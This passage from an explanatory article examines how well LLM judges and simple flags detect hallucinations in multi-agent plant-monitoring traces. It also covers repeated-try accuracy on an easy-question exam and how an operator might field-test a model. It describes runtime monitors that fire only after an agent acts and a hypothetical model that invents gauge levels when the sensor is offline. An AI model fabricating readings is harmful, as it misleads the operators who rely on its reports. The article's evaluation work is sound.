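| Referential | Refers to something absent from the earlier steps | 17 | 3 |

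The people found at least one hallucination in 68.3% of the traces, and the judge in 79.1%. On the 224 traces with complete labels, they compare as follows:

| | Person: hallucination | Person: none |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: hallucination** | 141 | 36 |
| **Judge: none** | 12 | 35 |

They agreed on 176 traces, or 78.6%. But because both flagged most traces, they would have agreed on 60.6% even if their verdicts had been unrelated. Cohen's kappa allows for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

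κ = (0.7857 − 0.6062) / (1 − 0.6062) = 0.456.

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.456 is moderate. The judge scored 0.855 on F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hallucinated traces that are flagged. This is slightly better than flagging every trace, which would have scored 0.812.

The judge flagged 36 of the 71 traces in which people found nothing wrong, a false-alarm rate of 51%. If a judge had the same detection and false-alarm rates in a plant where only 4% of traces contained a hallucination, about 7% of its alarms would be correct. It might do better there because the clean traces would be different, but the Trajel figures don't show that it would.

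Some details of the study make the comparison hard to interpret. The judge's prompt contains the expected answer, which wouldn't be available for a live question. Its definitions also differ from the paper's. The prompt defines a scope error as answering a different question, while the paper defines it as an agent exceeding its role. Badave and colleagues describe the human review as blind, but according to their protocol, each reviewer's file included the judge's verdict, with an instruction to ignore it at first. This may have raised the agreement.

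The kappa also compares one person with one model, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed. Manakul and colleagues report a kappa of 0.748 between two annotators on the simpler task of marking GPT-3's sentences as accurate or inaccurate. If people agree much less about long traces, some of the judge's apparent mistakes are open to dispute.

The answer key can be wrong even for questions with a single right answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and found that the official answers to 16 of them were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered those questions correctly would have lost points.

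### The clarity flag

Badave and colleagues also looked for signs of hallucination that take less effort to detect. They trained three classifiers on the traces, and the best had an AUROC of 0.689. A single yes-or-no flag for "clarity and justification" reached 0.908. People had found hallucinations in 94.3% of the traces without the flag and in 9.1% of those with it. The researchers conclude that the most practical way to detect hallucinations while the agents work is to run simple monitors built on such flags.

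The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. The paper describes the flags as available during the run, but according to its methods section, the evaluation framework sets them at the end. By then, an agent may already have issued a work order.

The flag is a judgment of whether the agents justified their reasoning, which is very close to asking whether evidence supports their claims. Its high score therefore mainly shows that two evaluations of a finished trace tend to agree. The trained classifiers are also a weak comparison, because 225 traces are very few to learn from and all three classifiers had a lower F1 than flagging every trace.

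A fairer test would set the flag after every step, using only what had happened so far, and see whether it predicted a later hallucination. Until someone runs that test, the flag could still be useful for checking a finished run before anyone acts on its report. In the chiller case, ordinary software could have stopped the run sooner, when the anomaly detector returned an empty result.

### Right once and right every time

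A model's accuracy on a single try can hide how often it fails over repeated use. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

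The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and the variations in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4%. Like the paired scores in PriorPair, the measure gives no credit when a model is right on one version of a scene and wrong on another.

Two models with the same single-try accuracy can fail in different ways. Suppose one model has a 97% chance of being right on each attempt at any question, while another always gets the same 97 out of 100 questions right and the other three wrong. If each question is asked four times, the first model will be right all four times on 88.5% of questions, and the second on 97%. Asking again would expose many of the first model's mistakes but none of the second's. The top five models in the exam scored 100%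 when one success in several attempts was enough, which suggests that their failures are mostly like the first model's.

Small error rates add up quickly for an operator. A model that reads a gauge once an hour with 97% accuracy has only a 48% chance of making no mistakes in a day, assuming its errors are independent. If its errors instead all occur when sunlight hits the dial, it may read the gauge correctly for weeks and then misread it for a whole afternoon.

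Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. This is a good reason to connect a digital gauge directly rather than point a camera at a dial. But the 73% is a share of the errors, not the rate at which models misread images, and it also depends on how many questions had pictures.

The overall scores also don't measure everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it in four tries, and they favoured failures that would look absurd. The exam used single questions and answers, without tools, so it doesn't show how an error would affect the later steps of a robot's task.

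### From a laboratory score to a particular plant

A laboratory score is most useful for comparing models under the same conditions and for ruling some out. If a model can't count mugs consistently, it would be unwise to let it count parts on a conveyor. A good score is weaker evidence that a model will work in a plant, because the plant may have questions, instruments and lighting that the test did not include. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) notes that hallucination benchmarks often cover only one task, such as answering questions or summarising text. An operator whose model reads sensors, searches manuals and issues work orders would need evidence on each task and on the full sequence.

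The best evidence comes from running the model at the plant without letting it control anything and comparing its claims with careful measurements. If 300 independent checks find no error, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate under those conditions is below 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would pass all 300 only 4.9% of the time. Showing a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 checks without an error. The sample must include claims that no detector flagged, or it will miss the errors that detectors fail to catch, which matter most.

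Three hundred readings from one quiet afternoon are not independent tests, because a model that keeps repeating its first answer would pass if the level hardly moves. Faults are also rare, so months of normal operation may contain no leak or blocked inlet. The operator can stage some faults by unplugging the gauge, closing a valve or supplying an old reading. The operator should report the results of these tests separately, because a model that is right on 99.9% of ordinary readings but invents a level whenever the gauge is offline would still have an excellent average.

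A robot needs testing in the rooms where it will work. Moving its camera or changing the floor could alter what it perceives, and an update to the language model could change the robot's behaviour even if nothing else changes. For this reason, NIST recommends continued testing or monitoring of systems in use, and notes that people may have to intervene when a system can't detect or correct its own errors.

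NIST is also preparing guidance for critical infrastructure. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note for that guidance, gives the example of plant monitoring systems that watch for changes in the environment "outside verified regions of validity". For the tank, the operator could record that the tests covered levels from 0.5 m to 2.5 m, with a working gauge and readings less than a minute old. If any of those conditions fails, ordinary software can stop using the model's claims and call a person.
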